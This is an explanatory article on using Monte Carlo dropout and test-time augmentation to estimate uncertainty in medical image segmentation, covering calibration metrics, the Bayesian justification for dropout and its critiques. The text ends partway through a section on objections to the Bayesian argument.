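# Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation as uncertainty estimates in medical image segmentation

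## What a segmentation network predicts and what its uncertainty should tell

Medical image segmentation marks which parts of a scan belong to a structure of interest, such as a tumour or an organ. A computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is a three-dimensional grid of small volumes called voxels (pixels in a flat image), and a segmentation gives each voxel a label. Together, the labels form a mask, which clinicians use to measure a tumour during treatment and to plan therapy. Neural networks now produce these masks automatically, but a mask looks equally definite everywhere, including where it is wrong.

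Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation are two ways to look for those places with relatively little computation. Both run one trained network many times on the same scan, with a small random change in each run, or pass, and treat disagreement between passes as a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, while test-time augmentation alters the image, for example by flipping or rotating it. Judging what they add requires knowing what a single ordinary pass already provides, which is somewhat more than a mask.

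### From scan to mask

Most segmentation networks descend from the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015) for microscope images. Its contracting path applies small learned filters and repeatedly halves the resolution, so deeper layers summarise larger regions of the image. An expanding path restores the resolution step by step. Downsampling loses fine detail, so skip connections carry the detailed output of early layers directly to the expanding path, as Dorfner, Patel and colleagues explain in *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* (2025).

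At the far end each voxel has a list of numbers (64 of them in the original U-Net), and a last layer turns the list into one activation a_k for each class k. The softmax function converts the activations into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

These are all positive and sum to 1. With only two classes, foreground and background, a single activation a and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) are enough. The output is a map of probabilities, which a threshold turns into a mask. In *Spectral Adapters for Segment Anything Model-based Segmentation of Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2026), the baseline network's probabilities become a tumour mask at a threshold of 0.5. With more classes, the usual rule is to take the most probable one. The competition entry *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* (2026) has five outputs per voxel, for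 background and four tumour classes. Both rules discard information about uncertainty, since a voxel at 0.51 and a voxel at 0.99 look identical in the mask.

Researchers usually score the mask by its overlap with one an expert drew. The Dice score is twice the number of voxels the two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the expert marked 100 voxels and the network marked 80, with 72 in common, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no overlap score 0. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and report Dice points.

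By this measure, the 2015 U-Net design is still competitive. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared newer architectures with nnU-Net, a framework that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset, and found that most did not beat it. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) did beat it, by an average of 1.9 Dice points over 34 datasets, using a network of the same family pretrained on 2.1 million unlabelled scans. No other pretrained model in that comparison beat nnU-Net. The evidence is less settled for two-dimensional images. *Medical Image Segmentation* (Kutlusan and Li, 2026) got better results on data from other institutions by adapting a general-purpose vision model than by training U-Nets from scratch.

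### Dropout and augmentation as training techniques

Training adjusts the network's weights until its probabilities agree with the experts' masks. These masks are expensive, so there are rarely many. Ronneberger and colleagues had 30 annotated images for one of their tasks. A large network can fit so few examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new images, which is called overfitting.

Data augmentation counters it by altering the training images. Ronneberger and colleagues wanted their network to be robust to shifts, rotations and changes of grey value, and they emphasized elastic deformation most. They drew random displacements on a coarse three-by-three grid, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and interpolated between them to produce a smooth warp. The mask undergoes the same warp as the image, so each deformed pair is a new training example with a correct label.

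Dropout changes the network instead. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 (the dropout rate, r) every time they presented a training example. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units being there to correct it. They also described the procedure as training a huge number of different networks that share their weights. At test time they switched dropout off and halved the units' outgoing weights to compensate for all of them being active, because one pass through this "mean network" gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging many networks with dropped units.

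The original U-Net also had dropout layers at the end of its contracting path. Dropout and data augmentation are ordinarily used only during training, so running the same scan twice gives the same probabilities.

### Why one probability is an incomplete statement

One reason to distrust a foreground probability of 0.83 as a measure of confidence is that it may be too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network to classify small photographs and found that its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the two matched closely in a much older five-layer design. They traced part of the problem to the training objective: once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by pushing the probabilities further towards 0 and 1. That evidence is nearly a decade old and concerns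 whole-image classification. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer designs combined high accuracy with trustworthy probabilities.

The softmax function has limitations that better training does not remove. It depends only on the differences between activations, so activations of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do 10 and 8. Its probabilities must also sum to 1 across the available classes. A network trained on healthy tissue and one kind of tumour therefore has no output for "neither of these", and it can give a new kind of lesion a 0.99 probability of being healthy tissue.

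Even a well-behaved 0.5 leaves open why the voxel is doubtful.

### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

When a tumour's edge fades gradually into the surrounding tissue, competent experts will draw it in different places, and none of them is plainly mistaken. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) simulates this case with a blurred sphere and three artificial experts, the most cautious of whom marks a region only a tenth the size of the most generous one's. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. More training examples of the same kind would not remove it, only show more precisely how much experts differ, though a sharper scan might settle where the edge lies.

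A network can also perform worse on a lesion type that is absent from its training set. Kahl and colleagues trained networks on solid and partly solid lung nodules and tested them on non-solid ones, which look different on CT. The mean Dice score fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The natural remedy is to add non-solid nodules to the training set. Uncertainty that can be reduced in this way is called epistemic. It comes from the model's limited knowledge and shrinks with more suitable training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into general use in computer vision.

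The nodule experiment is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the test images and the training images. This is a routine problem that a new scanner or hospital can also cause. Across seven such changes of dataset, Harsy and colleagues' network dropped from 84.4 Dice points to 74.9, and that was the best result among the models they compared.

Aleatoric uncertainty is easier to check than epistemic uncertainty, because researchers can ask several experts to outline the same lesion and see where they differ. No such reference exists for epistemic uncertainty. When Kahl and colleagues trained a network on spheres and tested it on cubes and spheres of unfamiliar brightness, they could not say in advance which voxels should be uncertain, because that depended on whether the network had learned to use shape or brightness. Real scans usually contain both kinds of uncertainty at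 once, and defining the two does not establish whether any method can separate them.

### Measures of uncertainty quality

The Dice score does not measure confidence. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 voxels that it labels with confidence 0.8 are labeled correctly. (For a two-class network, the confidence is the probability of the label it chose.) The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the voxels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the voxels.

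Suppose 100 voxels fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 voxels with an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are correct, so its accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. The second has 40 voxels with an average confidence of 0.70, and 24 of them are correct, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the voxels gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

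If we now add 900 easy background voxels in a bin of their own, with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.99, the ECE drops to 0.007 even though nothing has improved at the tumour. Most of a typical scan is background, so a low ECE over the whole scan is weak evidence about the voxels near a lesion. Because this is a serious weakness in segmentation, Kahl and colleagues chose a variant that gives every bin equal weight.

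Calibration also does not show which voxels are wrong. A network that is right on 90 per cent of voxels and gives every voxel a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. To measure how well uncertainty separates wrong voxels from correct ones, researchers use the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Say two wrong voxels have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.3, and three correct voxels have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The wrong voxel has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct voxel (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong voxel has higher uncertainty than every correct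 one.

AUROC depends only on the order of the voxels' confidences, and ECE only on how closely they match observed frequencies, so a method can improve one without changing the other. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all activations by one constant fitted on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective at improving calibration, and in a two-class network it doesn't change the order of the voxels' confidences, so their AUROC stays the same. Because it needs no repeated passes, it is worth trying before running 20 passes per scan if the goal is only better-calibrated probabilities.

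Both repeated-pass methods are typically compared with deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately from different random initializations. The disagreement among the networks serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) first tested ensembles for this purpose; before then, people had combined networks mainly to improve accuracy. An ensemble commonly has five networks and so requires five full trainings, while Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation each require one.

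### What an uncertainty map is for

An uncertainty map gives every voxel a value for doubt, alongside the mask. It has several possible uses, and they ask for different things.

| Use | What the uncertainty has to do | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a reader to doubtful regions | Be higher on wrong voxels than on correct ones | Error-detection AUROC |
| Flagging failed scans | Yield one score per scan that rises as the Dice score falls | Quality of the scans that remain after setting aside the most uncertain |
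| Expressing expert disagreement | Be high where experts' outlines differ | Correlation with the variation between several experts' masks |
| Noticing unfamiliar images | Yield one score per scan that is higher under distribution shift | AUROC over whole images |

The AUROC in the last row measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This differs from the error-detection AUROC, so a good value for one is not evidence of a good value for the other.

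Researchers disagree about the first use. The survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) lists highlighting regions for clinicians to review as one of the main benefits of modelling uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues doubt that anyone would hand over individual pixels to a human, and they test for failures only at the level of whole images. Both positions have some merit. A radiologist who corrects outlines by hand works on one region at a time, but somebody must first decide which scans to open, and a voxel map has to be reduced to a single number per scan before it can guide that decision.

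In principle, each use also depends on a different kind of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) expect expert disagreement to follow aleatoric uncertainty, detection of unfamiliar images to follow epistemic uncertainty, and calibration to reflect the total. Mistakes can come from either source.

A method can therefore do well at one job and badly at another. In Kahl and colleagues' comparison of five methods, the stochastic segmentation network, which is trained to generate several plausible masks for one image, was the best at reproducing disagreement between experts but fell short at detecting failed segmentations. Performance also depends on the dataset. Christensen and colleagues ranked 19 combinations of methods on calibration, expert disagreement and unfamiliar images. An ordinary network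 with Monte Carlo dropout had an average rank of 4.3 on MRI scans of throat tumours and 5.4 on photographs of the retina, but only 10.5 on CT images of lung nodules.

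## How Monte Carlo dropout produces repeated predictions

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, so it needs no special network or new training objective. "Monte Carlo" is the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. Researchers had already averaged predictions made with dropout on to improve accuracy before Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, that the spread of the predictions measures the model's uncertainty.

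### The procedure

1. Train the network with dropout at rate r in some of its layers, dividing the surviving units by 1 − r to keep the average signal unchanged.
2. At test time, leave dropout on and put everything else in test mode.
3. Run the same scan through the network T times, drawing a new random pattern of dropped units (a dropout mask) for each pass.
4. Store the T probability maps. Their mean, p̄, gives the segmentation, and the variation between them gives the uncertainty.

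Step 2 needs care because deep learning software usually switches the whole network between training and test mode at once. Training mode also affects batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by a mean and a variance. In that mode they compute both from the current batch of images, so the spread between passes would no longer come from dropout alone. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, therefore turn on only the dropout layers and keep the normalisation layers in test mode. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, also used fixed statistics from the training set, and got better results when they computed those statistics with dropout off.

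Suppose the last layer adds up four features to get a voxel's activation, and they contribute 1.2, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5. The sum is 2.0, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.88. Now let r be 0.25, and suppose each pass drops exactly one feature, which is the average number. Dropping each feature in turn gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.81, 0.97 and 0.88. At another voxel, all four features contribute 0.5. An ordinary pass also gives this voxel 0.88, and the probability stays the same whichever feature is dropped. Real passes drop varying numbers of features, so it would change a little. Monte Carlo dropout marks the first voxel as more uncertain because its prediction depends on particular features, some of which conflict.

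### Why dropout might approximate Bayesian inference

That example shows sensitivity to missing features, which is not obviously the same as limited knowledge. Gal and Ghahramani's argument is meant to connect the two.

Ordinary training finds one set of weights, ω. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior distribution p(ω) over all possible weights and uses the training data D to turn it into a posterior distribution p(ω | D), which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a new image x averages over all of them:

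p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Epistemic uncertainty arises when the data leave many different networks plausible and these networks disagree about the input x. Computing the posterior distribution over the weights ω is infeasible for a network with millions of them, so variational inference uses a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that behaves exactly like dropout. For layer i,

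W_i = M_i · diag(z_i)

where M_i is an ordinary weight matrix and each entry of z_i is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. A zero removes all the weights attached to one unit. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as drawing a dropout mask, and the only quantities left to learn are the matrices M_i.

The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Making q close to the posterior by this measure is equivalent to minimising

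−Σ_n ∫ q(ω) log p(y_n | x_n, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The sum measures how well the weights predict the N training labels, and the KL term penalises distance from the prior. Each integral averages over every possible dropout mask, but one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate. When these estimates replace the integrals, the sum becomes the ordinary classification loss with dropout switched on.

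The KL term takes more work. The prior is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/l, while q puts all its probability on isolated points, so the divergence between them is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with an extremely narrow bell curve, assume that the layers have many units, and discard the large constant that results. What remains is approximately (1 − r)l²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, plus a similar term for the biases. Dividing everything by N gives

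(1/N) Σ_n −log p(y_n | x_n, ω̂_n) + λ Σ_i ‖M_i‖², with λ = (1 − r)l²/(2N)

where ω̂_n is the network left by the mask for example n. The λ term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. So anyone who trains a classifier with dropout and weight decay is already fitting q, and the T test passes are samples from it. Their mean approximates the Bayesian prediction.

Segmentation practice often does not fully meet the conditions of the derivation. The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, and treats the weights of any layer without it as known exactly. It also requires the loss to be a log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy. Damiano, Lanzarone and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan repeatability*, trained their kidney segmentation networks on losses based on the Dice score, which are not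 log-likelihoods. Finally, λ encodes a prior belief about the size of the weights, but people usually choose it for accuracy. The passes can still be useful, but these departures make "samples from the posterior" a loose description of them, even before considering the more basic objections to the Bayesian reading.

### Where to put dropout

Dropout in every layer can damage the segmentation itself. Kendall and colleagues adapted the method to segmentation early on, using street scenes rather than medical scans. Their network, SegNet, has an encoder and a decoder like the U-Net. They tried dropout at a rate of 0.5 in several places in a small version of SegNet. The table gives the mean intersection over union (the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area) as a percentage.

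| Dropout after | Test images, dropout off | Test images, mean of 50 passes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 46.4 | – | 92.7 |
| All encoder units | 53.4 | 54.0 | 86.3 |
| All decoder units | 48.8 | 46.1 | 92.4 |
| All encoder and decoder units | 54.2 | 54.0 | 80.6 |
| The four central units | 55.7 | 55.8 | 85.9 |
| The deepest encoder unit | 53.1 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| The last decoder unit | 46.9 | 46.8 | 92.3 |

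Dropout worked best in the central layers. Applying it to every layer was too strong, and the network fitted even its training images less well, while applying it just before the output made almost no difference. Kendall and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and corners, which any good network needs, whereas deeper layers represent shape and context, which can vary more between good networks.

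Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from training with dropout. Averaging 50 passes adds at most 0.6 points over a single pass with dropout off, and with dropout in the decoder, it lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. By contrast, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) found that turning dropout off at test time works poorly when dropout follows convolutional layers, and that averaging passes fixes the problem. The benefit of averaging evidently depends on the network, and it does not justify running 50 passes if the uncertainty map isn't needed.

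The table also doesn't measure the quality of the uncertainty. Kendall and colleagues compared the uncertainty maps only by eye and thought them similar, with high values at object borders and on ambiguous objects. In a U-Net, skip connections carry fine detail around the deepest layers, so dropout confined to those layers leaves that detail identical in every pass. Only the coarse features then vary between passes, and this may matter for a thin or faint boundary.

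### How much to drop

The rate r controls how much noise dropout adds. A unit with value a becomes either 0 or a/(1 − r), so its standard deviation is a·√(r/(1 − r)). That is 0.23a at a rate of 0.05 and 1.0a at 0.5. In *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) compared a U-Net with a rate of 0.05 after every convolution against versions with 0.5 at a few positions.

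Researchers often choose the dropout rate based on segmentation performance. In *Bayesian QuickNAT*, Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) applied the method to whole-brain MRI segmentation. They put dropout after every encoder and decoder block and chose a rate of 0.2 because other values lowered accuracy. Damiano and colleagues chose 0.25 by minimising the loss on held-out images. Both are sensible ways to protect segmentation performance, but neither tests whether the spread of the predictions is the right size. An uncertainty map from a network with r = 0.5 can show more uncertainty than one from a network with r = 0.05, even if both networks have learned the same thing.

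Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let training choose the rate for each layer. If r can vary, the KL term for a layer with K units is, up to constants,

(1 − r)l²/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(r), with H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

H(r) is the entropy of the random choice to drop or keep a unit, and it is largest at r = 0.5. If the rate is fixed, H(r) is constant and can be left out of the training loss. When the rate is learned, this term pushes r towards 0.5, while the prediction loss pushes it down because dropped units make predictions worse. The KL term is weighted by 1/N, so the push towards 0.5 weakens with more training data, as epistemic uncertainty should.

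One obstacle is that training works by small adjustments along a gradient, and a unit that is either on or off has no gradient with respect to r. Gal and colleagues replace the coin flip with a soft value between 0 and 1:

z̃ = sigmoid((log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, z̃ is how far the unit is dropped, and a small t makes nearly all values of z̃ close to 0 or 1. On artificial data with a known amount of noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 in all layers with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Concrete dropout follows the Bayesian argument more closely than a rate chosen by hand, because r is learned from the same objective as the weights. It also avoids training a separate network for each candidate rate, which saves substantial computation for large 3D models.

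### Why dropping single units suits convolutions poorly

A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, called channels, by sliding one small filter per channel across its input. Standard dropout randomly sets individual values in these maps, called units, to zero, independently of one another. Neighbouring units usually carry similar information, so the next filter can recover much of what was dropped.

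When a 3 × 3 × 3 filter averages 27 equal values, dropout at r = 0.2 gives each value a relative standard deviation of 0.5. If dropout acts on each value independently, their average has a relative standard deviation of 0.5/√27, or about 0.10. If dropout instead removes or keeps the whole channel, all 27 values change together, and the average's relative standard deviation stays at 0.5, about five times as large at the same nominal rate.

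Edge-detecting filters have the opposite problem. They subtract neighbouring values, so they give zero in a uniform region. Independent dropout sets scattered values in that region to zero, and the filters respond to these gaps as if they were edges. Zeevi, Staib and Onofrey (2025) illustrate this in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* by comparing the gradients in a feature map before and after dropout at a rate of 0.1. After dropout, new edges appear and existing ones break up.

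Dropping whole channels avoids both effects. Wong and colleagues drop channels at a rate of 0.2 and describe the result as the model's sensitivity to the removal of feature channels. Dropping channels also fits the theory, because one mask per channel corresponds to one set of filters for the entire scan, so each pass uses a single network. Gal and Ghahramani's own convolutional version instead draws a new random variable for every combination of filter and image patch, so different parts of an image go through different networks in the same pass.

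Zeevi and colleagues propose another remedy, frequency dropout. A Fourier transform rewrites each feature map as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine texture. Their method randomly deletes some of these waves and transforms the map back. Each deletion changes the whole map slightly, so the disturbance follows existing structures instead of speckling them.

They compared frequency dropout with standard dropout on prostate MRI, liver CT and chest X-rays. They used 30 passes and tried six dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.32, with dropout in the encoder, the decoder or both. With each method at its best setting, uncertainty from frequency dropout matched the errors more closely. Accuracy differed most on liver tumours, where standard dropout lowered the original network's Dice score of 0.606 by 11.7 per cent and frequency dropout raised it by 3.5 per cent. On the other structures, both methods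 stayed within about 1 per cent of the original network.

The best settings differed between tasks, however, with higher dropout rates helping on the liver and lower ones on the lungs. Standard dropout generally did better in the encoder or throughout the network, while frequency dropout did better in the decoder. A user would have to tune either method on labelled scans of the same kind. The comparison is also rather small, with only 36 to 40 scans per task.

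### Adding dropout to a finished network

Some trained networks have no dropout to leave on, so it is worth checking a model's configuration before planning to use the method. The usual way out is to insert dropout layers after training. Zeevi and colleagues did this in all their experiments, with pretrained nnU-Net models for the prostate and liver, and for the lungs with MedSAM, a transformer adapted from the promptable Segment Anything model. (With a promptable model the prompt has to stay the same in every pass, or the spread will include the effect of changing it.)

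The Bayesian argument does not apply to dropout inserted after training, whether standard or in the frequency domain, because it depends on training having chosen the weights M_i to work well under random masks. Training without masks does not push a network to spread information across its units, so its response to losing some of them is a test of robustness. Wong and colleagues inserted dropout into a pretrained brain tumour network, SegResNet, and also trained a U-Net with dropout from the start because only a network trained that way satisfies the theory. The inserted dropout did little harm to accuracy, changing the mean Dice score by less than 0.01 for each tumour region.

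Ledda, Fumera and Roli studied when this shortcut works in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). They expected a narrow range of useful rates. If r is too high, accuracy collapses because the network was not trained with missing units, and if r is too low, the passes barely differ and the estimated uncertainty is far too small. Their crowd-counting experiments supported this. Errors grew so steeply at ordinary rates that they used rates between 0.001 and 0.01, at least 20 times lower than the 0.2 that Wong and colleagues used.

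Their remedy is to multiply the variance of the passes by a constant, which they compute on validation data:

C = (1/N) Σ_n (squared error of prediction n) / (variance of the passes for n)

If the squared errors are typically 50 times the variance, then C is about 50. Rescaling greatly improved the likelihood of the true values under the predictions, but in most of the crowd-counting cases the uncertainty remained poorly calibrated until C was adjusted again. On eight small tabular datasets, inserted dropout did better on average than dropout used in training. However, those networks had only 50 or 100 hidden units, and training with dropout left them too weak to fit the data.

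These tasks all involve predicting a number, and the correction does not transfer directly to class probabilities, where the prediction at a voxel is either right or wrong. Wong and colleagues cite Ledda and colleagues in support of inserting dropout, but calculate uncertainty directly from the passes without rescaling. This may not matter much for finding errors within a scan, since scaling every uncertainty value by the same constant does not change how the voxels rank. It matters more if someone reads the values as probabilities of error.

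Some transformer models need their outputs matched across passes before averaging. Mask2Former outputs a list of candidate objects, each with its own mask and class probabilities, and the fourth object in one pass may be the twenty-first in the next. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), which applies Monte Carlo dropout to this model on driving scenes, matches each mask to the closest one from the previous pass before taking the mean. A U-Net does not need this step because its outputs refer to fixed voxels and classes.

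### Passes, time and memory

The mean of T passes is a random estimate whose error shrinks with the square root of T. If a voxel's probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.045 with 20 passes and 0.028 with 50. Kendall and colleagues saw no further gain in accuracy after about 40 passes. Roy and colleagues found that the uncertainty map needs more passes than the segmentation does. On 13 scans of children, a group missing from their training data, the Dice score rose only from 0.801 with 3 passes to 0.807 with 18, while the average change in the uncertainty map from adding three passes fell from 0.00078 to 0.00009 over the same range. They chose to use 15 passes.

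Recent studies use somewhat more passes. Wong and colleagues used 20, Zeevi and colleagues used 30, and Damiano and colleagues used 50, after checking that more passes no longer changed the variability of their measurements. Processing one scan therefore takes roughly 20 to 50 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Roy and colleagues ran 15 passes over a whole brain in less than two minutes on 2018 hardware. Frequency dropout adds two Fourier transforms per affected feature map, so the computation it adds grows slightly faster than the size of the map.

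The passes do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run several at once to save time, if its memory allows. If the network applies no dropout before its deepest layers, the earlier layers give the same output on every pass and need to run only once.

Memory use depends mainly on the number of classes and the size of the scan. Roy and colleagues segmented 33 brain structures, and each probability map took about 2 GB, or about 30 GB for 15 passes. The set-up of Wong and colleagues needs much less memory. A cube of 128 voxels a side with three tumour outputs takes about 25 MB at four bytes per number, so 20 maps take about 0.5 GB. Storing all the maps is often unnecessary, because a program can keep running totals of the probabilities and their entropies and discard each map after use. Measures that compare whole segmentations, such as the variation in a structure's volume,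 need only the label maps, which were about 200 KB each for Roy and colleagues.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the repeated training of a deep ensemble, but 20 passes take four times as much computation per scan as an ensemble of five networks.

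## Whether dropout variation measures what the network does not know

If the passes are samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, as Gal and Ghahramani argued, their spread should narrow as training examples accumulate and be wider for inputs unlike the training data. Researchers can check both predictions in models small enough for the exact posterior to be known.

### A model with one weight

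The smallest possible network has a single weight w and predicts w·x for an input x. With dropout at rate r, one pass predicts

f = w·x·z/(1 − r)

where z is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. Suppose training minimises the squared loss, with no weight decay. Averaging over z, the loss for an example (x, y) is

E[(y − f)²] = (y − wx)² + w²x²·r/(1 − r)

The first term is the ordinary squared error and the second is the variance that dropout adds. Summing over N examples and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

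w = (1 − r)w*, with w* = Σ_n x_n y_n / Σ_n x_n²

Here w* is the least-squares weight, which training without dropout would find. A pass therefore predicts w*x if it keeps the weight and 0 if it drops it, and the variance across passes is

Var(f) = r(1 − r)w*²x²

N does not appear in this formula. More data makes w* a better estimate of the true slope, but the spread settles at a fixed value instead of shrinking to zero.

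The exact posterior is also easy to write down. If the labels have noise variance σ² and the prior on w is a bell curve with variance s², then

Var(w | D) = 1/(Σ_n x_n²/σ² + 1/s²)

The sum grows in proportion to N, so with enough data the variance falls as 1/N. The table compares the two standard deviations at x = 1, for w* = 2, r = 0.2, σ = 1, an average x_n² of 1 and a very broad prior.

| Training examples | Dropout passes | Exact posterior |
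|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Dropout can also understate uncertainty. Two examples at x = 1 with labels 1 and −1 give w* = 0, so every pass predicts 0 and the spread is 0, while the exact standard deviation is 0.71.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a similar result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For any network, loss and weight penalty, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples. They admit that the result is somewhat contrived, but it isolates the problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

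Osband had earlier framed the objection in terms of risk and uncertainty. Someone who has seen a coin land 500 times on each side knows that it is close to fair but still cannot predict the next toss. The unpredictability of the toss is risk (aleatoric uncertainty), and doubt about the coin's bias is uncertainty in Osband's narrower sense (epistemic uncertainty). A program that learns by trial and error needs to distinguish the two because it should explore where it has learned little. If it relied on a spread that never narrows, it would keep returning to what it has already tried thousands of times. In the one-weight model, the spread does not measure risk either, because its formula does not include the noise σ.

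One reply is that the duplication result holds the weight penalty fixed. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the Bayesian derivation requires weight decay to weaken as the dataset grows. This is a fair correction to the general claim, but it does not help the one-weight model. Weight decay pulls w towards zero, so weakening it makes w larger, and the spread grows with N until it reaches the value in the formula above.

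### Networks with spare units

The toy model has only one weight, so nothing can compensate when that weight is dropped. If 100 units carry the same signal, share the weight equally and drop out independently, the standard deviation across passes falls from 0.80 to 0.10 with the numbers in the table. Training favours such sharing because the loss includes the dropout variance. This lower value still does not depend on N, but a deep network can also learn to rearrange its features so that losing any one of them matters less, and the extent of this may depend on the data.

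There is good evidence that dropout variation measures what the network does not know. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a network with about 21 million parameters to recognise eight findings on chest X-rays. They trained ten versions on between 138 and 137,593 images, all with a dropout rate of 0.1. At every stage of training, more data lowered the spread of predictions across 30 passes. The dropout rate alone therefore does not determine the spread, even in a large network.

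In the same experiment, the spread also behaved unlike that of a posterior. At every dataset size, it fell for the first 20 to 30 rounds through the training images, then rose slowly as the network began to overfit. An exact posterior depends only on the model and the data, and neither changed between rounds 30 and 150. The rise may be a useful warning of overfitting, but it means the spread partly reflects the length of training. Hauke and colleagues also measured spread in the probabilities, which move less when they are near 0 or 1, so some of the narrowing with more data may come from more extreme predictions. Without an exact posterior for comparison, the experiment can show that the spread changes in the right direction but not that it is the right size.

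### Learning the dropout rate

Gal and colleagues accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. With the rate fixed, a network that has learned enough to be certain could reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which would make the predictions worse. They conclude that the rate has to fall to zero as the data grow without limit, and they propose concrete dropout as a remedy. In their test on artificial data, the spread fell as the training set grew, and the network's separate estimate of the noise approached the true value.

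A learned rate can therefore restore the narrowing, though not necessarily at the right speed. Osband and colleagues point out that concrete dropout comes with no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference. The one-weight model shows how large that error can be. With a broad prior and known noise, the objective that concrete dropout minimises is lowest at

r = 1/(1 + exp(w*² Σ_n x_n²/(2σ²)))

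After 10 examples, with the same numbers as before, r is about two in a billion and the standard deviation across passes is about 0.0001, compared with 0.32 for the exact posterior. The spread, which was previously too wide, is now thousands of times too narrow. The effect is again larger in this toy model than in a large network, which can lose some units without much harm and whose learned rates fall much more gently.

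Learning r also does little for unfamiliar inputs, since each layer uses the same rate for every image. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) trained networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from simulated pendulum measurements. They trained on accelerations between 5 and 15 m/s² and pendulums between 0.2 and 0.8 m long, then tested outside these ranges. None of the methods, which were concrete dropout, deep ensembles and a network with a learned distribution over its weights, raised its uncertainty enough, and the shortfall was clearest for concrete dropout.

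Tuning r by hand on held-out data has the same limit. It can correct the typical size of the spread on familiar images, but it cannot directly widen the spread where training data are missing.

### A posterior made of isolated points

The objections so far concern how the spread behaves. Two others concern whether the Bayesian argument is sound in the first place.

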